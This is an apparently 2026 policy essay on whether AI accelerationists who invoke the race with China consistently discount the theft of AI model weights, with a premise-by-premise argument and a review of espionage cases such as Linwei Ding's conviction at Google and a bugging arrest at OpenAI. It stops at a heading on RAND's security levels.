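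All of these cases involve attacks that use AI, and the roadmap does not discuss attacks on the laboratories that build it. It proposes an antitrust exception so that AI companies can share information about the misuse of their models for cybercrime. A similar exception could let laboratories warn each other about intruders, but a16z did not suggest one. The roadmap's section on infrastructure covers computing power, data and energy, but not the security of the buildings where developers keep their models.

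a16z mentioned model weights once in the roadmap. It accepted that developers of the more powerful models should publish basic facts, such as who built the model and when, but said that these disclosures should not require a company "to reveal trade secrets or model weights". The firm thus treats unpublished weights as property that a company may reasonably want to keep secret, but it did not ask Congress to protect them from theft.

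The same pattern appears in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a long 2026 conversation in which Collin McCune and Perault reviewed the debate in Washington for the firm's policy newsletter. The 14 listed topics include children, data centres, jobs, copyright, licensing and the powers of the states, but not theft or the security of weights. The omission was not a16z's alone, since the agenda partly followed the White House's proposals, which McCune grouped under children, communities, copyright and censorship. This is weaker evidence than the roadmap because a list of topics can miss a passing remark.

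In an essay on technology and national security, a16z came somewhat closer to discussing espionage and theft. The firm described the United States and China as competing for primacy, and said that security now required attention to digital sovereignty, resilient supply chains and trustworthy infrastructure. Trustworthy infrastructure might include protection from spies, but the phrase does not indicate how likely the firm thinks theft is or what it thinks should be done about it.

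Some of this has an innocent explanation. a16z lobbies for startups, and few startups have a model that a foreign intelligence service would go to great trouble to steal. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, and the firm generally prefers enforcing existing law to writing new rules for developers. But the roadmap also covers apprenticeships and the modernisation of government services, and one of its stated aims is to keep the United States in the lead. Theft could shorten that lead, so leaving it out is a real omission. We can't tell from it whether a16z thinks theft is unlikely, unpreventable or unimportant, so critics who attribute one of these views to the firm are guessing.

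### Claims that are hard to find

Hardly any prominent accelerationist seems to have said that theft is unlikely or that others overstate its danger. Andreessen and Musk called theft easy, and Horowitz, in Columbia's account, said America's adversaries are very good at surveillance. A critic who writes that accelerationists "deny" the risk of Chinese espionage would need to name one who does, because the best-known candidates have said nearly the opposite.

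It is almost as hard to find someone who says plainly that stolen AI would be worth little to China. Andreessen's remark that AI is "math" comes closest. He may have meant that governments cannot confine mathematical knowledge, which would be another futility claim, or that AI is much less dangerous than a bomb. If he meant the second, losing a secret would be less of a disaster, but the secret could still be valuable to the country that obtained it. Two other partners at the firm have also attacked the nuclear comparison. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) discussed why people had "wrongly equated" open source with nuclear risk. That discussion concerns the danger of publishing models and does not settle what a stolen one would be worth.

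Andreessen's fear of Chinese surveillance could support the view that theft matters little, although he did not use it that way. Fortune (2023) reported his observation that Chinese companies already led the world in AI security cameras. If surveillance is the main danger, China can pursue much of it with its own technology, and a stolen American model might add little. But this argument applies only to surveillance, and a more capable model could matter a great deal for Chinese hacking or military research.

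People who say the copying is not theft are mostly talking about distillation. In July 2026, Horowitz discussed distillation and China's part in open-source AI on a podcast that a16z advertised as a defence of open models. The advertisement does not include his view on whether distillation is theft.

The table below lists the main statements. "None" in the last column means the speaker took theft seriously or was making a different point.

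| Speaker | Date | Claim | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | 30 January 2024 | Security is very hard without open source | None: the point concerns flaws in software | Cowen |
| Vinod Khosla | March 2024 | AI matters more to national security than the Manhattan Project did, and the best AI should have compulsory protection | None: he took theft seriously | Confino |
| Marc Andreessen | 3 March 2024 | Laboratory security is "swiss cheese", and he assumes that China downloads research and code every night | Secrecy is futile, in the sense that it has already failed | Confino |
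| Marc Andreessen | 3 March 2024 | AI "isn't nukes, it's math" | Unclear: either secrecy is futile or the loss matters less | Confino |
| Elon Musk | 3 March 2024 | A state could easily steal OpenAI's secrets | None: he called theft easy | Hetzner |
| a16z's policy staff | March 2025 | China may catch up if America neglects competitiveness | Silence | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
| Ben Horowitz | October 2025 | Many Chinese nationals help American companies | None: he did not connect them with theft | Fortune |
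| Ben Horowitz, in paraphrase | November 2025 | Secrecy cannot secure America's lead, since even the Manhattan Project had spies | Secrecy is futile | Columbia Business School |
| a16z, summarising Horowitz | April 2026 | Laboratories with so many Chinese staff could never keep secrets | Secrecy is futile | a16z |
| a16z | Late 2025 or 2026 | Congress should address AI-assisted attacks, and disclosure rules should not expose weights | Silence | a16z |
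| Collin McCune and Matt Perault | 2026 | Fourteen topics in AI policy, none of them theft | Silence | McCune and Perault |

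## When the two positions contradict each other

The charge of inconsistency is easier to test as an argument. It needs five premises:

1. It would be so serious for China to catch up that the government should judge AI policy by its effect on the American lead.
2. Without stronger protection, China is likely to steal American AI.
3. Stronger protection can make theft much less likely.
4. Protection saves more of the lead than it costs.
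5. Developers will not protect themselves well enough unless the law requires it.

The five premises imply that the law should require protection, so a person who accepts them all and opposes every such requirement is inconsistent. Rejecting even one premise avoids the inconsistency, although the rejection may be a mistake.

The premises can be combined in a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that China steals a leading American model, or the methods behind it, in a given year under present security, and let *q* be the chance once the law requires more protection. Let *m* be the months of lead that such a theft would erase, and *c* the months by which the requirement would slow American developers. Protection then saves (*p* − *q*) × *m* months on average, and premise 4 is true if that is more than *c*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that protection cuts the chance of theft from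 50% to 20% and that a theft erases four months of lead. Protection then saves 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 months, so the requirement is worth having if it slows developers by two weeks but not if it slows them by two months.

Security measures have drawbacks other than delay. Vetting and monitoring staff intrudes on their lives, and secrecy stops researchers from learning from one another. An accelerationist may reject premise 4 for reasons like these, but must then accept the same kind of reasoning from safety campaigners, who may think a rule is worth losing a few months of the lead because of the harm it prevents.

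The two positions contradict each other only if the speaker also means the same thing by "the lead" when condemning regulation and when considering theft. The conclusion concerns security requirements in general, so someone can oppose one bill that contains a security clause without being inconsistent, since the bill may have other faults.

### Contradiction, double standard and neglect

A logical contradiction is the most serious failing and the hardest to prove. A critic needs the speaker's own statements on all five premises and on the requirement itself, and public figures rarely say that much.

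A double standard means accepting thin evidence for one threat to the lead over China while demanding strong evidence for another. For example, an investor might be certain, without giving a figure, that a testing rule would let China win the race, but dismiss espionage because nobody has produced a stolen model. This is a double standard even if both conclusions turn out to be right. Asking the same questions about both threats exposes it: how likely is the loss, how many months of the lead would disappear, and what is the evidence?

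Scott Alexander described two double standards in Astral Codex Ten, both about chip exports, his main complaint. Some people argue that export controls only force Chinese engineers to become more efficient. He asked them whether America should then pass safety rules a hundred times stricter than those proposed, since these would also leave its developers with fewer chips. By his account, they dropped the argument. Another argument for exports is that a large American lead would frighten Beijing into a crash programme to make its own chips. Alexander replied that anyone who wants a small lead for that reason cannot also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they would shrink it. He did not name the people he had argued with, so his examples are more useful for recognising a double standard than for showing that a particular person holds one.

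Neglect is a lesser failing than contradiction, because a speaker who discusses one danger and leaves out the other has said nothing inconsistent. How bad the omission is depends on the speaker's purpose. Someone giving an interview about startup finance has no duty to discuss espionage, but a lobbyist who tells Congress how to keep America ahead has more of a duty to do so.

### Three invented investors

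Three imaginary investors, Dana, Felix and Ruth, all oppose a safety bill because they think it would help China.

Dana believes that China has already stolen everything. She seems to reject premise 3, since nobody can protect what has already been stolen. But laboratories keep developing new models and methods that earlier thefts could not have included. To reject premise 3, Dana has to believe not only that spies have succeeded so far, but that they will keep succeeding whatever anyone does, which is a much stronger claim.

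Dana's belief about theft also undermines her objection to the bill. If China copies everything that American developers produce, America's lead is the time it takes to copy, say two months. When American developers slow down, China has less to copy and slows down too, so the lead remains two months. It shrinks only if the Americans become so slow that China's own research overtakes what it can steal. A modest safety rule would therefore reduce America's lead little or not at all. Dana can answer that she means a lead in chips, or in the use of AI, which spies cannot copy as easily, but she must then explain how a safety test for new models would damage that lead.

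Felix agrees that theft is likely and that protection works, but he trusts companies to protect themselves because a laboratory that has spent billions on a model has good reason to guard it. He rejects premise 5 and is consistent, but he may be wrong because the company does not bear the whole loss from a theft. Suppose a security measure costs $50 million and prevents an expected loss of $90 million, of which $30 million would fall on the company and the rest on the country. The measure is worth taking, but the company would lose money by taking it.

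If Felix trusts laboratories to prevent theft because theft would hurt them, he should presumably also trust them to prevent accidents for the same reason. He could then oppose the bill without mentioning China. If he trusts them to prevent theft but not accidents, he needs to explain why.

Ruth has never mentioned theft, and she has neither accepted nor rejected premises 2 to 5, so a critic can accuse her of neglect but not of contradiction. The critic should ask her about them. She might agree with Dana or Felix, or she might favour a security law. But if she accepted all five premises and still opposed every security requirement, she would contradict herself.

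### Which premise each speaker rejects

It is harder to tell whether a real speaker holds both positions, and it is easy to treat several speakers as one. a16z's podcasts and posts carry a notice that the views in them are those of individual staff members, not the firm. A belief of Andreessen's and an omission from the firm's policy papers therefore do not show that one person has contradicted himself.

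| Speaker | Position on theft or protection | Premise rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Laboratories are easy to rob, but guarding them like the Manhattan Project would be absurd | 4: protection is worth its cost |
| Marc Andreessen | AI is "math", not a nuclear weapon | Unclear: 3 or 4 |
| Ben Horowitz, in paraphrase | Even the Manhattan Project had spies, and clamping down slows innovation | 3: protection works; partly 4 |
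| a16z, summarising Horowitz | Laboratories with so many Chinese staff could never keep secrets | 3: protection works |
| a16z's policy papers | They do not mention the theft of models | None |
| Elon Musk | A state could easily steal OpenAI's secrets | None: he supports premise 2 |
| Vinod Khosla | The most advanced AI should have compulsory protection | None: he accepts the conclusion |

Nobody in the table denies that theft is likely, or claims that developers already protect themselves well enough.

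Andreessen's remarks on Chinese dominance and on the laboratories' poor security suggest he accepts premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. This leaves premise 4, which he rejected after considering only the most expensive kind of protection. He did not ask whether cheaper measures, such as vetting the cleaners or disabling USB ports, would save more than they cost.

Andreessen could defend his position by saying that he mainly fears Chinese surveillance, and that a stolen American model would add little to it. But this defence would also weaken his case against safety rules for the most advanced models, since delaying those models by a few weeks would do little to help China sell surveillance cameras. He should give the lead in the best models the same importance when he discusses theft as when he discusses regulation.

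Horowitz rejects premise 3, so the five-premise argument does not show that he is inconsistent. He still faces Dana's difficulty, because a country that cannot keep secrets has no long lead in them that a regulator could lose. He would probably answer that he means a different lead, in the open models that the rest of the world adopts.

The case for American open-source AI is the version of the China argument that depends least on theft. In making that case, a16z wrote that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It also cited its own study with OpenRouter, in which Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. If the contest is over whose published models people build on, stealing a closed model helps China only indirectly, by helping its developers publish something better. Someone who holds only this view can discount theft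 and oppose limits on open release without contradiction, but the view gives them no reason to oppose safety tests for closed models.

### What a financial interest can show

a16z gains from light regulation and cheap models, because the startups it funds would have to pay for compliance and for access to AI. Other investors are in the same position. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI Pits LLM Giants*, reported that more than 200 startups and investors, including leaders from Y Combinator, were forming a "Little Tech Alliance". Its first campaign was against any ban on Chinese open models. Kimi K3, which had prompted talk of a ban, cost about a third as much as its main American competitors.

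None of this refutes what these investors say. Whether a rule would delay a model by a month depends on the rule and the model, not on whether the speaker has money at stake. Rejecting a claim because of the speaker's circumstances is a mistake that philosophers call a circumstantial *ad hominem*.

A financial interest affects how much weight an unsupported statement deserves. A statement is evidence for a claim if the speaker would be more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. If an investor would say that regulation helps China whether or not that was true, the statement is not evidence either way. Any figures the investor supplies still count, because other people can check them.

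Self-interest can also explain why people keep making an argument. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* collects earlier uses of the argument that regulation would make America fall behind China. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress, in a hearing on privacy, that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors if they could not innovate in areas such as facial recognition. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple warned that antitrust bills would undermine American technology leadership. When companies use much the same argument against privacy, antitrust and AI laws, their dislike of regulation probably explains its popularity better than the facts about China do, though the argument could still be right about AI.

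A better test of sincerity is whether people stick to their argument when it goes against their own interests. Alexander accuses industry leaders of talking up the race with China to avoid regulation and then selling China their best technology. If someone drops the argument whenever it threatens their income, it is probably not their real reason for opposing regulation. But this test doesn't help much in explaining a16z's silence on theft. A security rule for the largest laboratories would cost most startups nothing, so a firm that lobbies for startups might ignore the subject whether or not it was sincere about China.

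### The same charge against closed laboratories and safety advocates

Closed laboratories and safety advocates can make the opposite mistake by stressing Chinese theft when they want security measures or export controls, then treating the race with China as unimportant when someone cites it to oppose regulation. Anthropic is a good test case because it asks for security measures, export controls and regulation.

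Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described large-scale Chinese distillation of American models as "systematic industrial espionage". Anthropic called for tighter chip controls and a law making clear that such distillation is illegal, and hoped these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It sells access to the models it says Chinese developers copy, so it would profit if the copying stopped. As with a16z, this interest is a reason to check its evidence but does not make its claims false.

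In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He wanted developers to protect their model weights with strong security, so he accepts the conclusion of the five-premise argument. He also asked for compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models, modelled on American aviation safety rules. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

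Amodei did not estimate how much this testing would shrink the lead. He acknowledged that regulation can discourage innovation and drew an example from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He wrote that a fixed list of requirements could easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, and that legislation is much harder to correct than a voluntary policy. These points help his opponents' case, and they carry extra weight because he is asking for regulation.

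Amodei (2025) had already answered the China argument in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, where he wrote that the real danger to the American lead was American chips in Chinese data centres, not one state law that applied only to the largest companies. This was a fair reply about California's SB 53, but it does not cover a system in which the government can hold back a model. If Anthropic wants a heavier rule, it needs a new estimate of how much that rule would reduce the lead.

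*2028* offers the start of a better answer. In it, Anthropic argued that a close race would push companies to release models hastily and make governments reluctant to regulate. On this view, export controls and defences against copying would add months to America's lead, and the country could use some of them for safety. If the lead grew from seven months to 12 and testing took one month, America would still be further ahead than before. But this argument depends on the controls being adopted. Anyone who relies on it should say whether the testing would still be worthwhile if Washington let China buy the chips.

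In another statement, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that testing would be effective only if it were global. He thought China might agree to some cooperation because it too would want to prevent biological attacks. Global testing would not put American developers at a disadvantage, but China has not agreed to it, and Anthropic has already proposed legislation for the United States.

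Safety advocates outside the companies also need to keep their arguments up to date. *Regulate or Compete?* appeared when, in its words, China's best alternative to ChatGPT was "simply subpar". It argued that the American lead seemed large enough to allow time for safety rules, even if they stifled innovation. Anyone who used a large lead to justify regulation should be more cautious about regulating when the lead is six to eight months. Alexander handles this better. He estimated the cost of the bills he supported and accepted that Chinese competition would become a relevant objection if much stronger rules arrived after China had solved its chip shortage.

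### Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture

David Sacks thinks self-interest explains Anthropic's policy. In October 2025, Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

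Sacks also accused Anthropic of having a partisan motive, claiming that it kept Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). Amodei said the company hired people from both parties. In July 2026, after leaving the White House, Sacks suggested that Anthropic was using safety concerns to protect its closed models from competition (Quartz, 2026).

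These motives are hard to prove or disprove, but we can check whom the rules would burden. SB 53's requirement to publish safety procedures exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objected that a ten-person startup could not staff a complex compliance programme, but such a startup would almost certainly be exempt.

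Anthropic could gain from compulsory testing even if the law exempted every startup, because regulatory capture is still possible among larger companies. A developer just above the exemption threshold has much less revenue than Anthropic to pay lawyers and testers. A company that publishes its model weights may also find it harder to satisfy a regulator, since it cannot withdraw a model after release.

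Two of Amodei's statements make it harder to believe that Anthropic simply supports whatever would hurt its rivals. He opposed a ban on open weights, though he conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He also says that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control. However, he made both statements in his own defense, and a company can give up one advantage while pursuing another.

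*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports a more useful objection, which Sacks made in August 2026. He compared an AI regulator to a DMV, the American state office that issues driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that this would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Neither man estimated how long an American model would have to wait.

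Sacks also wrote that advanced AI was too powerful to centralise. Someone who fears concentrated power more than a Chinese lead could reject premise 1 and oppose both safety rules and compulsory secrecy for that reason. But that person could not also treat the effect on the lead as decisive when arguing against regulation.

Alexander answers the China argument by saying that securing secrets and modest regulation can both preserve a lead. He points out that SB 53 makes the largest developers report how they secure their unreleased weights, so a safety law may also make theft harder. He estimates that the bills he considered would cause a delay of at most about six days. If we again assume that a theft would shorten the lead by four months, or about 120 days, a law that caused a six-day delay would break even if it lowered the chance of theft by five percentage points. A rule that delayed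 every model by 30 days would have to lower it by 25 points. Alexander's reply is therefore plausible for a light rule that really improves security, but much less so for the kind of approval system that Sacks described.

Sacks did not discuss theft in the remarks Kahn reported, so they support at most a charge that he neglected it. Alexander's complaint about Sacks's work to loosen chip controls is more serious.

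## How strong the evidence of Chinese theft is

Premise 2 is that China is likely to steal American AI unless developers protect it better. The accelerationists who have discussed theft accept this, but it still needs evidence. The best evidence would be a conviction, because prosecutors must prove their case to a jury and a judge can overturn a guilty verdict. Officials who accuse China may have good intelligence, but outsiders can't examine it. Companies know the most about what happened on their own premises, but they choose how much to disclose. Expert judgement and China's record in other industries are evidence of what its spies want and can do, but not of whether they have stolen from a particular laboratory.

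### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 to help develop the data centres where it trains AI. In May 2022 he began copying confidential documents. He put the text into a notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, by the spring of 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a smaller figure of more than 2,000 pages, which appears to count only the material containing trade secrets.

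The documents described Google's specialised AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. A rival could use this information to build a better data centre for training AI. None of the trade secrets the department described were model weights.

While still working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he circulated a document about Google's computing platform with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google ID card so he would seem to be at the office.

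Google became suspicious of Ding only in December 2023 and took his laptop on 4 January 2024, the day before he planned to leave, according to Tweak.dk's *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder*. Ding had started uploading files about 19 months before Google suspected him, using an account on Google's own cloud service. By December 2023 he had also downloaded the files to his own computer.

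In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Stealing a trade secret is economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had too little evidence of such intent or knowledge and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He upheld the theft convictions.

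The acquittal depended heavily on dates. Prosecutors had based the charges on the uploads, which ended in the spring of 2023. Their clearest evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state came from later that year, when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and planned to work with state-controlled bodies. Chhabria would not infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn. Ding's lawyer said the prosecutors could have avoided the problem by telling the jury that Ding meant to benefit China when he downloaded the files in December. The ruling leaves open whether he hoped to help China by the time Google caught him.

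On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and restitution of about $189,000. He thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Prosecutors had sought nearly six years, according to Atkins's *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026), while the defence had proposed three months of home confinement. The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

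The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that "the government proved a theft and did not prove a state". This distinction matters less to premise 2 than it did to the prosecutors, because a Chinese startup with Google's methods could narrow the American lead without any order from Beijing. But the case is not evidence that Chinese intelligence services direct thefts from American AI companies. The FBI said in January that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government", but a judge has since overturned the espionage convictions.

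### What the US government has alleged

The State Department can sanction a foreign company without convincing a jury. On 19 October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan, which it accused of engaging in or benefiting from "significant theft of trade secrets", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor, and three affiliates, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding.

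MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus grew out of a Chinese programme that Y Combinator started in 2018 and abandoned a year later, so the accusation has no bearing on Y Combinator's own conduct. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, though Beijing would presumably say this whether or not it was true.

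American accusations of spying for China have a mixed record in court. In February 2026 John Harold Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser, was acquitted of conspiring to steal confidential information for Chinese agents but convicted of lying to investigators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). In July the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese industrial group. Criminal courts are often the hardest place to get a result, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary on that decision, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A failed prosecution doesn't prove that no theft occurred, but it is a reason to give an untested accusation much less weight than a conviction.

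Some Trump administration officials have alleged more broadly that Chinese nationals at AI and technology companies share secrets with Beijing. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reported that China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, so the allegation could cast suspicion on many people. One engineer's conviction is not enough to support the allegation, and neither are the government's complaints about distillation, which does not require an employee's help.

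### Spying at OpenAI

The most serious espionage case at an AI laboratory in 2026 involves Saudi Arabia, not China. On 30 September, OpenAI found a small recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Reuters' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

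Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reported that security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. Prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from that month on his computer, and that he had uploaded some files to Dropbox. UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities* reported that he denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The FBI believes he installed the device about two days before OpenAI found it, but if the prosecutors are right about the recordings, OpenAI may not have stopped him early.

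Prosecutors have not charged him with working for a foreign government. He often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. But prosecutors did not say in the court filing whether the royal had asked him to record or steal anything, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*. As with Ding, an employee's hopes of a career abroad are hard to tell apart from spying for a state.

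The allegations make Andreessen's description of the laboratories more believable. In 2024 he imagined a bribed cleaner plugging a USB device into a laptop, and prosecutors now allege that an engineer plugged one into a television. If an employee could bug an executive conference room, someone recruited by China might have been able to do the same. The allegations support the view that a determined insider can collect secrets at a leading laboratory, but they are not evidence that China has done so.

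AI companies take the danger seriously. In training sessions, OpenAI has asked its staff to imagine that a friendly parent at a playground is a spy, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. Hiring costs money, so it is better evidence of what a company believes than a public statement. The playground spy was a training scenario, so it isn't evidence of an actual case.

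### What China wants from American AI

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) describes China's incentives to steal American AI as "mixed" and says they were limited until recently but are becoming stronger. Andrew Lohn, who leads researchers on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave this testimony on 30 April to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

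AI companies are attractive targets for theft partly because the best models now help with hacking. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public at the time, so Lohn said China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to an intelligence service. Many of these companies are young, have little experience with skilled spies, and make money by giving huge numbers of people access to their models.

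Lohn also gave reasons why China might be less interested. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, while China wants its cheaper models used as widely as possible. Beijing blocks American AI services, and by April it had not bought the advanced chips Washington had agreed to sell. It fears depending on technology the United States could cut off in a crisis. It may also worry that American developers have built their own views, or even hidden triggers, into their models.

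These are mainly reasons not to use American AI as a product. They would not stop an intelligence service from stealing a model to study it or use it to attack foreign networks. Fear of hidden triggers also would not matter much to someone stealing a training method, since a Chinese developer could use the method to train its own model. China may therefore want American research more than American model weights.

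Despite these mixed incentives, Lohn said China was "certainly taking active steps" to acquire American AI technology. His examples were recruiting researchers (sometimes by coercion), smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, and distillation. He listed model weights among the things China might want to steal, but gave no example of China stealing any.

Lohn also described China's hacking record outside AI. Its hackers attacked the US government and defence contractors more than 20 years ago in the Titan Rain campaign, and stole intellectual property from large American technology companies in 2009. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would not hack to steal commercial secrets, but Lohn now hears little optimism that China will hold back. Insiders have helped too. Sidley recalled that Walter Liew received a 15-year sentence for economic espionage in 2014.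 This record makes it likely that China will try to steal valuable AI, but it is a poorer guide to whether a theft of weights has succeeded, because a closely guarded model may be much harder to steal than an archive of documents.

### Whether China has stolen a frontier model

None of these convictions, accusations or disclosures confirms that the Chinese state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

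Let *t* be the probability you would give to a past theft before considering the lack of a confirmed case, and let *d* be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. There are two ways to end up without a confirmed case. Either a theft happened and stayed hidden, which has probability *t*(1 − *d*), or no theft happened, which has probability 1 − *t*. The revised probability of a theft is the first of these divided by their sum:

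*t*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *td*)

How much the lack of a confirmed case should reassure you depends on *d*, the share of thefts that become public. If you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a theft has happened, and only one theft in ten becomes public, your estimate should fall to about 47%. If eight in ten become public, it should fall to about 17%.

*d* is probably low. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Ding went undetected for 19 months even though he was seeking investors for a company that would copy Google's technology. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding had behaved more blatantly than other suspects. A professional spy would be more discreet and therefore harder to catch.

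Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. A laboratory that admitted the theft of its best model could alarm customers and investors, invite lawsuits and show other attackers where it was weak. A prosecution might force it to discuss the stolen secrets in court. Intelligence agencies that discover a theft may hide it to protect their sources. Even a company willing to disclose a theft might not know enough to announce one.

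Companies do sometimes report thefts. Google and OpenAI both referred their cases to the FBI, and the three leading American developers have publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation. But Google and OpenAI had each identified a single employee to blame, and the developers complaining of distillation were accusing customers of misusing a service. A company that disclosed the theft of its model's weights would have to admit that its own security had failed, so these complaints are a poor guide to whether it would do so.

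### Two ways to overstate the evidence

Premise 2 is well supported if "American AI" includes research and technical documents. Ding stole valuable AI secrets while building a company in China, and Chinese hackers have stolen from large technology companies before. If "American AI" means the weights of a leading model, the premise is a reasonable forecast based on China's motives and past conduct, but nobody has enough data to give a reliable probability. People who call the risk inflated can correctly point out that no public evidence establishes a theft of weights and that a judge overturned the espionage convictions in the best-known case, but these facts don't make theft unlikely. Randy Watt, a security consultant, told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he was guessing, and his firm sells security assessments.

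Andreessen made the opposite overstatement in March 2024, when he assumed, without offering evidence, that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. Three days after his post, prosecutors unsealed the indictment of Ding, which supported Andreessen's low opinion of security in American AI. But Ding's theft was much smaller than what Andreessen described, since he copied documents about one company's data centres by hand over about a year. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

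The behaviour of Chinese developers also counts against Andreessen's assumption. A company that had an American model's weights would have little reason to collect millions of its answers for distillation. Chinese models also trail American ones by months. Neither point is conclusive, because an intelligence service might keep stolen weights from Chinese companies, and a shortage of chips could leave China behind even if it knew every American method. The lack of a confirmed theft does not support Andreessen either, because in the calculation above it can only lower the probability that China has stolen a model or leave it unchanged.

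## Whether American AI secrets can be protected

Premise 3 says that stronger protection can make theft much less likely, and the futility claim denies it. Nobody seems to have published that claim as a complete argument, but remarks by Andreessen and Horowitz supply most of these steps:

1. A determined state can break into any ordinary company.
2. Only wartime secrecy would stop it.
3. Americans will not accept wartime secrecy in a commercial industry.
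4. Trying to keep AI secrets is therefore pointless, and openness costs nothing.

Step 1 is close to the truth. The research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Step 3 is plausible because few software engineers would choose to work under the rules of a weapons laboratory.

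The argument fails at step 2, which treats protection as all or nothing. Protection that stops or delays some attacks is still useful, even if only wartime secrecy would stop every attack by a strong state.

Openness would also have a downside even if China could steal everything. A Chinese agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, whereas publication would give the model to every government and criminal group on the same day. So the possibility of Chinese theft doesn't justify publishing models, although there are good arguments for doing so.

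### RAND's five security levels

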